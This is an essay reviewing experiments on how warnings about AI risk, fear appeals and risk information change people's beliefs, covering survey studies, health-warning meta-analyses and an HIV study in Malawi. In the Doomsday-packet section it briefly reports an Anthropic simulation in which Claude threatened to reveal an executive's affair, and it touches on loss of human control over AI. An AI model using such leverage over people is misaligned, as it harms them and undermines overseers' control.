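*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an American survey experiment in which a one-sentence warning had very little effect. Among participants who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", 55 percent supported its development, compared with 58 percent of those who read no such sentence. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, which did not influence their opinions. Ruth's two-minute clip might have more effect than a still picture.

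In another American experiment, from May 2024, people read either a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits or the risks of AI, or, in the control group, only a short definition of AI. They then rated how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and people's quality of life. On a 7-point scale, the 877 people who read about risks gave answers 0.8 points more negative than the 1,330 people in the control group. The 829 people who read about benefits gave answers 0.4 points more positive than the control group, so the article on risks had twice the effect of the article on benefits.

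This experiment can't show whether specific beliefs changed. The article covered nearly all the subjects in the questions, so there was no untouched subject for comparison. Participants also tended to give similar answers to all five questions (the average correlation was about 0.7), and the researchers combined them into one score. People who had read about the risks of AI also became slightly more inclined to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones, by 0.22 points. They could have become more negative about technology in general, or they may have treated AI as one more example of science creating problems.

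The comparison with the control group is also flawed. The researchers removed everyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they couldn't screen out impatient people in the control group, which had no article to read. If impatient people have different views about AI, the groups were no longer alike.

### The "Doomsday" packet

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages to read. They mainly tested whether it matters if a text describes AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks". They compared two versions of neutral articles on each of two topics: language models and recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Among the 718 people who read these, the wording made no clear difference to any of 13 outcomes.

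To check that reading could change people's views at all, they gave 100 others a packet they called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models behaved like disloyal employees. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

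After each article, participants answered three questions about it, such as what "goal drift" means (an AI's objectives gradually moving away from their original purpose). Hou and colleagues kept only participants who answered at least seven of the nine questions correctly, which left 97 Doomsday readers. These readers had therefore understood the basic content, which few other studies of AI warnings have shown about their participants. But nobody took the quiz before reading, so the results don't show how much they already knew.

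The 97 readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, by 0.40 points on a 5-point scale, and less confident in safety testing, by 0.32 points. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. For the question about society, the data were about 147,000 times as likely if people's views had changed as if they had not. For the questions about testing, the factor was 37.

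The result on loss of control was inconclusive. Average agreement that humans may lose control of AI surprisingly fell from 3.21 to 3.07 after people read several pages about that danger, probably because the statements they were asked about had changed. Before the reading, one of the three statements was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is hard to deny. Afterwards, one was that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Hou and colleagues used different statements so that nobody would answer the same one twice, but people would probably have agreed less with the second set even if they had read nothing in between.

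The analysis of the Doomsday packet compared the same people before and after reading it, without a control group. But readers of the neutral packets answered the same two sets of questions, and the published averages are enough to use those readers as a control group.

| Average change after reading | Doomsday | Neutral, language models | Neutral, recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |
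| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |

Agreement about loss of control fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers. They ended up 0.2 to 0.6 points more inclined than readers of neutral articles to think that humans may lose control. In this comparison, the effects on safety testing and on society also grow, to about half a point each. The range for loss of control is wide because the two kinds of neutral article had different effects. Perhaps an article about Netflix suggestions makes AI seem rather harmless. The groups may not be fully comparable, since Hou and colleagues excluded 16 percent of the people who read about language models but only 3 percent of the Doomsday readers.

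The packet did not make people more negative about everything. Hou and colleagues also asked whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, both before and after people read the packet. On the combined score for these questions, the data were seven times as likely if the Doomsday readers had not changed their minds as if they had. Among the experiments on AI warnings, this is the best evidence that a frightening text can change some beliefs without changing others.

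It is less clear whether the beliefs that changed became more accurate. The Anthropic report described dangerous behaviour that testers had found in simulations. One reader could reasonably conclude that testing works, and another that companies build systems that need a lot of it. There is no agreed answer to questions such as how far testing can prevent unexpected outcomes, so neither reader's beliefs can be scored for accuracy. The Doomsday readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards, which critics of such language would see as a step towards misunderstanding it.

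### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a live audience. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions afterward.

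About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The changes depended on how much people said they had known about the subject.

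| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what one would expect if people were learning, since newcomers are hearing the standard arguments for the first time, while experts have already taken them into account and shouldn't count them again. But newcomers may also be easier to persuade, whether or not the arguments are good. In Alexander's experiment, concern rose by 0.8 points among people with little familiarity and by 0.5 points overall, but he considered the difference too small to mean much.

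The result for experts is especially fragile because it rests on two people out of ten who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard many new arguments might decide in hindsight that they had known only "a little", which would by itself create part of the pattern.

Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a 5-point scale, and by 0.80 among people with little familiarity. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about the subject. But a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same result, so higher confidence is an improvement only if people's estimates are accurate enough to justify it.

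The study had no control group. Both researchers had been on stage, and one had argued for the conclusion the audience moved towards. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with a speaker but doesn't remove it. Half of those present are also missing from the results.

The audience's estimates moved away from the obvious benchmarks. AI researchers averaged 16.2 percent in the 2023 survey, and the audience was 34 percentage points above that before the event and 41 points above it afterwards. The audience also moved further from both camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Within the audience, newcomers and self-described experts started with similar estimates and finished further apart.

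The benchmarks come from questions without the "unimpeded" condition, so the comparison doesn't prove that the audience became less accurate. An attendee could answer 57 percent and still have an overall estimate of about 20 percent, the concerned camp's median, if they saw a 35 percent chance that nobody would intervene and expected no catastrophe if someone did. For a fair comparison, Kestin and Soares would have needed to ask attendees how likely they thought intervention was.

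The audience moved closer to the views of the most pessimistic experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one of them, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent.

### Warnings for AI experts

Severin Field randomly assigned one of four short readings to each of 111 people who work on AI, most of them academic researchers. Three were warnings: a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the fears about AI, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED magazine article about a way to prevent malicious uses of AI, which did not mention existential risk.

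Before and after the reading, participants rated nine statements taken from common objections to AI safety. This design is well suited to showing which beliefs a warning changes. For example, a reader could change their mind about "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which is a claim about control, without changing their mind about "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", which is a claim about machine learning (ML) methods.

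Field found no significant change on any of the measures. Participants became slightly less inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The vivid scenario had about the same effect as the WIRED article. Participants generally found the readings plausible, Russell's most of all, which is another case where approval of a text is a poor indicator of its effect.

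The study was too small to detect a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per group. With groups this small, a simple comparison has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is at least about 0.85, far larger than the effects in the bigger experiments. Asking the same people twice helps somewhat, but the study would probably still have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

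In Field's survey, 15 percent of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than humans, agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the other experts. These answers seem to suggest that knowledge makes experts more concerned, and Field infers that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and some of the participants worked in AI safety research. Field's experiment could have supported the idea that knowledge raises concern if the readings had changed people's minds. They barely did, though reading a passage for a few minutes is a weak substitute for knowing the research.

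### Size, persistence and accuracy

The studies used different scales, so the simplest way to compare their results is to express each change as a share of its scale's range.

| Message | What changed | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (Slate Star Codex) | Concern, before and after | 0.5 of 9 points | 6% |
| Five headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability for existential harm, against no headlines | 0.25 to 0.28 of 4 points | 6–7% |
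| Mock news article, 2024 | Expected effects of AI, against a definition | 0.8 of 6 points | 13% |
| Doomsday packet (Hou and colleagues) | AI's effect on society, against neutral articles | About 0.5 of 4 points | 12–13% |
| Harvard event (Kestin and Soares) | Chance of catastrophe, before and after | 6.4 of 100 points | 6% |

If the standard deviation is about a quarter of the scale in each study, these effects are roughly 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations, or small to medium. This is a rough estimate because the actual spread of answers will differ between studies. More reading doesn't reliably produce more change. People who glanced at five headlines moved about as far along their scale as people who attended an hour-long lecture, although the two groups answered very different questions and the lecture audience started out much more worried.

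Differences between audiences are much larger than the effect of any message. Before Soares spoke, his listeners' average estimate was 34 points higher than the AI researchers' average. Someone who compared the audiences of two AI talks only after the talks could easily mistake such a difference for a speaker's effect.

Almost all the evidence on whether the effects of warnings last comes from Alexander's 2016 follow-up. Two thirds of the effect remained after one month, which is respectable for a single essay, but more than a third of the participants had dropped out, and most of the rest were already interested in the subject. The other experiments measured people's answers in the same session as the warning. Outside an experiment, people who read a warning may see a reassuring article the next day, and none of these studies show which would influence them more.

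There is even less evidence on accuracy. No study compared readers of a warning with a control group on a quiz of true and false claims about AI, or asked them for forecasts that could soon be checked. In some cases the changes were partly specific. The Doomsday readers did not change their views on doctors and teachers, and the existential headlines had a somewhat larger effect on views of existential harms than on views of other harms. But a specific change can still be a mistake if the article was wrong about that danger.

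In Alexander's table, participants became slightly more inclined to expect human-level AI before 2100, by 0.2 points out of 10. This change looks better in hindsight, because the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The panel's date doesn't help answer the essays' most important questions, which were whether such an AI would turn hostile and whether humans could stop it.

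## Fear and the belief that something can be done

Five headlines about extinction describe a danger but not what readers could do about it. Psychologists who study warnings about smoking, cancer and dangerous driving think this omission matters because frightened people who see no way to reduce a danger may try to reduce their fear instead.

### Acting on the danger or on the fear

The best-known account of how this happens is the extended parallel process model, which Witte (1992) proposed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* to explain why fear appeals sometimes fail. Earlier theories could explain why more frightening messages often persuaded more people, but not why some messages had the opposite effect.

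In the model, readers first judge how bad the harm would be (severity) and whether it could happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, they never consider the message's advice. If it seems serious, they become frightened and then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

People who answer yes to both questions concentrate on the danger and tend to follow the advice, which Witte calls danger control. People who answer no turn to fear control, where they try to stop feeling afraid, which they can do by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* describes them as distancing themselves from the risk emotionally or denying it. A summary by The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development communication, gives the example of an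 anti-smoking advertisement that contains only a threat. It will probably work for non-smokers, who only have to carry on as they are, and fail for smokers, who have to quit.

Suppose Ruth reads an article about criminals who use AI to imitate people's voices and phone their relatives to ask for money. The article recommends that families agree on a code word. That would probably help, and she can do it tonight, so the model predicts that she will. She then reads that humans may lose control of AI and that the world should halt the development of more powerful systems. She may doubt that a halt would last, and she certainly can't bring one about alone. If she is frightened enough, the model predicts that she will stop reading or decide that the risk is hype.

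Researchers measure fear control by asking people about their reactions. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, tested an online Red Cross course on 230 people with unhealthy habits, most of them in Mexico. They measured suppression by asking whether participants wanted to think about the diseases in the course. They measured reappraisal by having participants rate excuses like the idea that doctors will find a cure, and denial by having them rate statements like the claim that the information was exaggerated.

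One version of the course contained only threats, and two others added practical advice, one before the threats and the other after. Their effects did not detectably differ. Participants who believed more strongly in the advice were more willing to change their habits and less inclined to suppress the threat or explain it away. But they were more inclined to deny it, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. The denial score came from two statements, and participants' answers to the two were rather inconsistent, so that result may come from a flaw in the measure.

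These questions would be hard to use for AI, because interpreting the answers requires assuming that the danger is real. A smoker who thinks the risks of smoking are exaggerated is mistaken, and can fairly be described as in denial. Someone who says the same about extinction from AI may be fending off fear, or may have studied the arguments and found them weak. After weeks of work on the subject, many of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration would presumably have agreed that the risk is exaggerated. "Researchers will find a way to make AI safe" could likewise be an excuse or a considered forecast. Suppression is easier to interpret, because not wanting to think about AI implies no view on how dangerous it is.

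Psychologists also disagree about whether defensive reactions make a warning less persuasive. *The impact of vulnerability to and severity of a health risk* proposes a rival theory in which these reactions contribute to the warning's effect.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, combined the results of many experiments and largely supported the model. Strong fear appeals were more persuasive than weak ones. Behaviour changed most when a strong fear appeal came with a high-efficacy message, and people reacted most defensively when it came with a low-efficacy message.

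Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought that flawed methods had caused much of the confusion in this research. The model concerns combinations of threat and efficacy, so they accepted only experiments that varied both independently and measured what people did. Such an experiment needs at least four groups, one for each combination of high or low threat with high or low efficacy. Only six studies qualified. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). When efficacy was low, the effect of threat was negative but fell just short of statistical significance. They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless a pilot study shows that the campaign raises efficacy.

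Two years later, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29. The effect was 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and still 0.21 for messages without one. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated two kinds of efficacy that earlier meta-analyses had mostly combined. Fear appeals worked better when they told people the recommended action was effective (response efficacy), with an effect of 0.35 compared with 0.18 for messages that did not. Telling people they could carry out the action (self-efficacy) made no difference, with an effect of 0.29 for messages that included such a statement and 0.31 for those that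 did not.

| | Peters and colleagues | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments accepted | Threat and efficacy varied independently | One group saw a more frightening message than another | The same, if the report described the efficacy information |
| Outcomes | Behaviour | Attitudes, intentions or behaviour | Intentions or behaviour |
| Amount of evidence | 6 studies | 248 samples | 158 comparisons |
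| Effect of fear appeals | 0.31 with high efficacy | 0.29 overall | 0.31 overall |
| Effect without efficacy | None that was significant | 0.21 without an efficacy statement | 0.18 without response efficacy information |

The last row contains most of the disagreement, but its three entries describe different things. A message without an efficacy statement need not leave people feeling helpless. A warning about car crashes, for example, can omit that seat belts work because everyone knows it. In the experiments that Peters and his colleagues accepted, the researchers deliberately created a low-efficacy condition, sometimes by telling people that the action was hard or useless. One study in Tannenbaum's collection urged people with bulimia to seek help. The frightening message had an effect of 1.40 on those who read that this would be easy, and −0.60 on those who read that it would probably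 be difficult to admit the problem to a stranger. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so the negative one could be chance, but one would expect a fear appeal to backfire in this kind of study.

The outcomes measured also differ, and saying that one will get vaccinated is easier than doing it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample, although they report that separate analyses gave consistent results.

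The finding of no backfire applies to the average effect, and some messages may still do harm. In Tannenbaum's collection, the average was 0.29, but about 85 percent of the variation between samples reflected real differences in effect rather than chance. The lowest average for any type of message was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning. With 18 samples, the true average for these messages could lie between −0.41 and 0.18.

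Comparing messages from different studies has another weakness, because studies that include efficacy statements may also have better writing or an easier recommendation. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore looked separately at experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy information, and compared only the groups that saw a highly frightening message. In these 19 comparisons, high-efficacy messages did better than the others by 0.79. Peters and his colleagues had found a similar effect of efficacy, 0.71, when threat was high. Both figures are more than twice the average effect of fear appeals. The meta-analyses differ on what happens to people who feel helpless, but they show that frightened people respond strongly to credible advice. More fear is a poor substitute for such advice, since highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that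 allowed the comparison.

The finding that self-efficacy adds nothing is weaker than it sounds, because only one of the 84 reports that Bigsby and Albarracín used included an experiment that varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy. They also cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, which compared interventions by whether they had changed people's beliefs. Interventions that raised only perceived response efficacy had an advantage of 0.38, while those that raised both kinds had an advantage of 0.98. Perhaps self-efficacy matters a good deal, but merely telling people in a leaflet that something is easy doesn't make them feel more capable.

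Publication bias could inflate all of these numbers. If journals reject disappointing results, the small studies they publish will tend to report larger effects than the big ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. Bigsby and Albarracín found some sign of bias with one of several statistical cut-offs, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only from 0.25 to 0.24. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the tests work less well when effects vary as much as they do here, and they can detect hardly anything with only six studies, as in the 2013 meta-analysis.

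According to Bigsby and Albarracín, the final analysis in the earliest of the four, by Witte and Allen, used an ordinary statistical test instead of the version designed for meta-analysis. It also counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either kind of efficacy information. The result for defensive reactions is plausible, but these choices make it less secure than its frequent citation suggests.

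### Persuasion without an answer key

All these effect sizes measure persuasion. Tannenbaum and colleagues scored an effect as positive whenever people who saw the more frightening message moved further in its direction. Researchers measured attitudes by asking, for example, whether an action was wise or foolish, and intentions by asking about plans such as learning to do a breast self-examination. They measured behaviour using people's own reports or sources such as medical records. None of these measures shows whether people's beliefs about the danger became more accurate.

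That choice is reasonable for messages about smoking, because doctors agree that people should quit. But the method would rate a false alarm just as highly. A 1974 experiment in Tannenbaum's collection tested warnings about marijuana and about a drug that did not exist. The marijuana warnings had slightly negative effects on people's intentions, −0.05 among non-users and −0.17 among users. The warning about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the collection. Presumably people already had opinions about marijuana but knew only what the researchers told them about the other drug. Many people know little about advanced AI, so a warning about it might also sway them easily, whether or not it was true.

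Information about whether an action works raises the same problem. Bigsby and Albarracín describe an experiment in which some participants read that condoms can prevent HIV infection and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. The researchers meant the first statement to strengthen people's belief that condoms work and the second to weaken it, but both statements are true, and a well-informed person would know both. Bigsby and Albarracín advise campaigners always to tell people that the recommended action works. Condom campaigners can follow this advice honestly by saying how much condoms reduce the risk. Nobody knows how much a new law or a pause in development would reduce the risk from AI, so a writer who follows the advice may have to claim more than the evidence supports.

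This literature is limited evidence even of how fear appeals about AI would persuade people. Most of the experiments were about health, most of the samples were university students, and the advice was usually about the reader's own habits. The closest topic to AI is probably the environment and society, where one person's actions make little difference. In the 2022 meta-analysis, fear appeals on this topic had an effect of 0.06 on intentions and behaviour, the smallest of the ten topics. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an effect of 0.24. They also found larger effects for one-time actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21), so a frightened reader is probably more likely to sign a petition than to campaign every weekend.

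Fear was much easier to produce than any of these outcomes. In the 71 of 248 samples that measured fear directly, the frightening messages raised it by 1.00, but raised attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30. A researcher who measured only fear would have greatly overestimated how far people would follow the advice. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites psychologists who argue that fear alone does not predict which action someone will take, such as selling shares, checking a forecast or running.

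### Anger at being told what to do

People may also reject a warning because they resent its tone. Psychologists call this reactance, a mix of anger and critical thoughts that arises when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose. *You must stop using this product* is more likely to cause reactance than *you may want to consider the alternatives*.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Language that threatened people's freedom increased anger (*r* = 0.21, or a *d* of about 0.4) and critical thoughts (*r* = 0.17) compared with gentler wording. Describing what people would lose by ignoring the advice, rather than what they would gain by following it, made no detectable difference, although only six comparisons tested this. People seem to resent a demanding tone more than bad news.

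Angrier people were also less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. If anger caused all of that difference, the anger added by forceful wording would produce a correlation of only about −0.05 between forceful wording and persuasion (0.21 × −0.23, or a *d* of roughly −0.1). The true effect of the anger may be smaller, because people who disagreed with a message from the start probably found it more irritating. Replacing "you must demand a ban" with milder wording should therefore bring a modest benefit.

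Reactance also makes understanding harder to measure. Readers who resent an article may say in a survey that the risk is low to defy its writer, even if they learned a lot from it. Their answers to factual questions should be less affected, since an annoyed reader can still correctly report what an AI agent did.

### Fear and hope in articles about AI

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested emotional appeals in warnings about AI for her dissertation. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce those risks. The mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope. Participants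 then reported the emotions they felt while reading and answered questions about risk, regulation and their own plans.

The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1, "extremely low", to 7, "extremely high". In the control group, 2 percent chose 7, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fear article. If the groups were of equal size, that is about 6 and 27 people. The share of the fear article's readers who chose 1 was a third of the share in the control group. Answers about how likely such a catastrophe was within 5 and 10 years showed the same differences between groups.

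Readers found the fear article the least credible, which partly offset the increase in perceived risk it caused. One explanation, based on the extended parallel process model, is that frightened readers may have protected themselves by finding fault with the text. Another is that readers may have noticed that the article covered only one side and sensibly discounted it.

The results for policy were different. Participants said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Support was higher after each of the three articles than in the control group. It was highest after the hope article, but the differences between articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed differences of less than 0.2 standard deviations, so the articles may not have been equally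 effective.

The hope article did well even though its readers saw less risk than readers of the fear article. The hope article's readers were more inclined to think regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. These two differences explain at least part of its result. Hopeful feelings don't seem to have been responsible. Across the experiment, people who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. These findings fit research on health warnings, in which frightened people responded best when they believed in the remedy.

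Fear mattered more for support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear article raised support the most. People who reported more fear were more favourable to a pause, and people who reported more hope were less so. That makes sense if readers of the hope article thought existing efforts might be enough. Readers of both articles were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months, but these effects were small, and nobody checked whether they did.

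The evidence about what caused these changes is weaker than the evidence that the articles had an effect. The computer assigned the articles at random, but not the readers' emotions or beliefs. Someone who already worried about AI may have reported more fear, more risk and more support for regulation, whichever article they read. Someone who already wanted regulation may have said it would work because they wanted it. The hope article also made the danger seem smaller and the remedies more promising at the same time, so it would not have met the standard that Peters and his colleagues set, which requires researchers to vary threat and efficacy separately.

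The question about whether regulation works also measured self-efficacy poorly, if at all. Ruth might be sure that a federal agency would make AI safer and equally sure that a letter to her representative won't help create one. In the model's terms, she perceives high response efficacy but has low self-efficacy. She would then say in a survey that she supports the agency but do nothing about it. Her inaction need not mean that she shares the fatalist's view that nothing anyone does will matter.

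Researchers could measure the first belief more exactly by asking for the chance of a catastrophe with the agency and without it. If Ruth answers 6 percent with the agency and 10 percent without it, she thinks the agency would reduce the risk by 40 percent. If a message then lowered her first answer to 2 percent and left the second at 10 percent, it would have raised her faith in regulation without making her more alarmed about unregulated AI. On a general question about risk, the same change could look like reassurance.

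The student urged readers to interpret her results cautiously. It was her first study of this kind, she had one summer for it, and she thought she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also had trouble choosing among the possible statistical analyses. Some of the significant differences may therefore be due to chance.

She used only one article for each emotion, so any effect of the fear article's particular examples or style is counted as an effect of fear. She tried to keep the three texts comparable and measured what readers felt, which helps, but adding more participants would not solve the problem. A better test would need several articles of each kind, preferably by different writers, with strong and weak descriptions of the danger each appearing both with and without a remedy.

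## When a higher risk estimate leads to giving up

People who learn that a danger is greater than they thought usually have more reason to take care. But some may conclude that the harm is coming anyway and that nothing they do will make much difference. A warning that doubles a reader's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe could therefore leave that reader less willing to act, and researchers who asked only for the estimate would count the warning as a success.

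### Certainty, futility and helplessness

Researchers define fatalism in different ways. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a study of attitudes to China's zero-COVID policy, defines it as the belief that catching a disease and dying are difficult to avoid. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* defines it as the belief that one's own actions have little or no effect on important outcomes. People also call themselves fatalistic when they feel helpless, which is an emotion rather than a belief.

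Someone can have any one of these without the others. Suppose Ruth thinks AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe if companies carry on as they are, but an international treaty would probably prevent it. She has a very high risk estimate and an excellent reason to support the treaty. Omar thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent whatever governments do. He is more of a fatalist than Ruth, because he believes no action would change the outcome. Ruth may still be the only one of them who ever feels helpless.

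Anyone who is certain that a catastrophe will happen under all circumstances must also think that a treaty would be futile. But a high estimate short of certainty implies nothing about whether the danger can be reduced.

Ruth may also doubt that she could help bring about a treaty. If a survey asked her and Omar whether they could do anything about AI risk, both might then answer no, but for quite different reasons.

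### How a higher risk can weaken the case for care

Giving up can follow from a correct calculation. Suppose each exposure to a danger has a probability *p* of causing the harm, independently of the others. The chance of escaping *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Someone who avoids one exposure still faces *n* − 1, and their total risk falls by

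$$\left[1-(1-p)^{n}\right]-\left[1-(1-p)^{n-1}\right]=p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

Avoiding an exposure helps only if that exposure would have caused the harm, which has probability *p*, and none of the others would have, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. As *p* increases, the first probability rises but the second falls. The table shows the result for ten exposures.

| Risk per exposure | Total risk from ten | Reduction from avoiding one |
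|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| 5% | 40.1% | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 65.1% | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 89.3% | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

The benefit of avoiding one exposure is greatest when the risk per exposure, *p*, equals 1/*n*, which is 10 percent for 10 exposures. As people's estimate of the risk rises toward 10 percent, they have more reason to avoid an exposure. Above 10 percent they have less, and at 50 percent they have almost none. With 100 exposures, the benefit peaks at 1 percent.

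All this assumes the other nine exposures are unavoidable, perhaps because they have already happened. Someone who could avoid all ten would eliminate the whole risk, and the higher *p* is, the more they would gain.

The same arithmetic applies to some AI policies. Suppose ten companies are building advanced AI and each has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. If Ruth puts *p* at 5 percent, a national law that stops one company lowers the total risk from 40 to 37 percent. If an article persuades her that *p* is 50 percent, the same law lowers it only from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, but a treaty that stopped all ten would look far more valuable to her than before. The article could thus make her lose interest in the law and become keener on a treaty.

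The companies use similar methods, so their risks are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case where either all ten would cause a catastrophe or none would, stopping one company doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe, whatever the level of risk.

### HIV in Malawi

In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, Kerwin (2022) tested whether people respond to risk in this way in southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. If a couple regularly has unprotected sex and one partner has HIV, the other has about a 10 percent chance of catching it in a year, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per act. The median participant's estimate for a single act was nearly a thousand times too high. One school textbook mentioned the risk only through the story of a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

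Someone who believes that story and has had unprotected sex several times may infer that they probably already have HIV, and so see little to gain from being careful. In Kerwin's version of the formula, raising the perceived risk starts to weaken the incentive to be careful once it passes 63 percent per act for someone with one unavoidable exposure, or 22 percent for someone with four.

Kerwin randomly assigned half of 70 villages to receive information. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 adults and, in the assigned half, ended the survey by telling them the true annual risk. One to four months later, they went through the previous seven days with 1,292 of the participants to record how often each had had sex.

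The information corrected much of the error. People in the control villages put the risk of infection from a single unprotected act with an infected partner at 74 percent on average, and the information lowered this estimate by nearly 40 percentage points. Participants also lowered their estimates of how many people had HIV, although the interviewers had told them only about transmission. A virus that spreads less easily should be less common, and Kerwin takes this change as a sign that people had understood the information and not just memorised a number.

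After participants heard the true figure, sexual activity rose by an average of about 15 percent among the nine tenths with lower initial estimates, as expected if people take more risks when a danger seems smaller. But among the tenth who had started with the highest estimates, it fell by 49 percent, or about 0.8 acts a week. They also became more likely to report having had an HIV test. The information had apparently given them reason to think they were still uninfected and had something to protect.

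This is the best evidence that exaggerated risk beliefs can cause fatalism, but it has limits. Kerwin randomised the information, but not what people believed beforehand. Those with the highest estimates were also older and had been sexually active for longer, and such differences might explain their different reaction. The result held after he adjusted for many of them. This group had only about 130 people, and the main results rely on what participants told interviewers about their sex lives.

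The details also fit the formula imperfectly. The formula predicts that behaviour changes direction gradually from a lower turning point, but the change was abrupt and occurred only among people whose initial estimates were above 80 percent. Kerwin suggests that people may use a cruder rule, that a little exposure is safe but anything above some threshold makes infection certain.

Behaviour would have been a poor test of whether this message informed people. Nearly all groups ended up with more accurate beliefs, but most then took slightly more risk and a few took much less. A health official who looked only at average sexual activity would have concluded that the information did harm.

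### The early weeks of COVID-19

An online experiment in late March 2020 found a similar reaction to a new disease, COVID-19 (Akesson, 2020, *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19*). Researchers randomly showed participants either an upper or a lower estimate of the virus's R0, the number of people one infected person would infect on average if nobody were immune. They used the random assignment to estimate how beliefs about infectiousness affected people's willingness to keep their distance from others.

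People who came to believe the virus was more infectious were less willing to keep their distance, perhaps because they felt they would catch it whatever they did. But Kerwin points out that the reaction did not vary between people as his model predicts, so a calculation about repeated exposures may not explain it.

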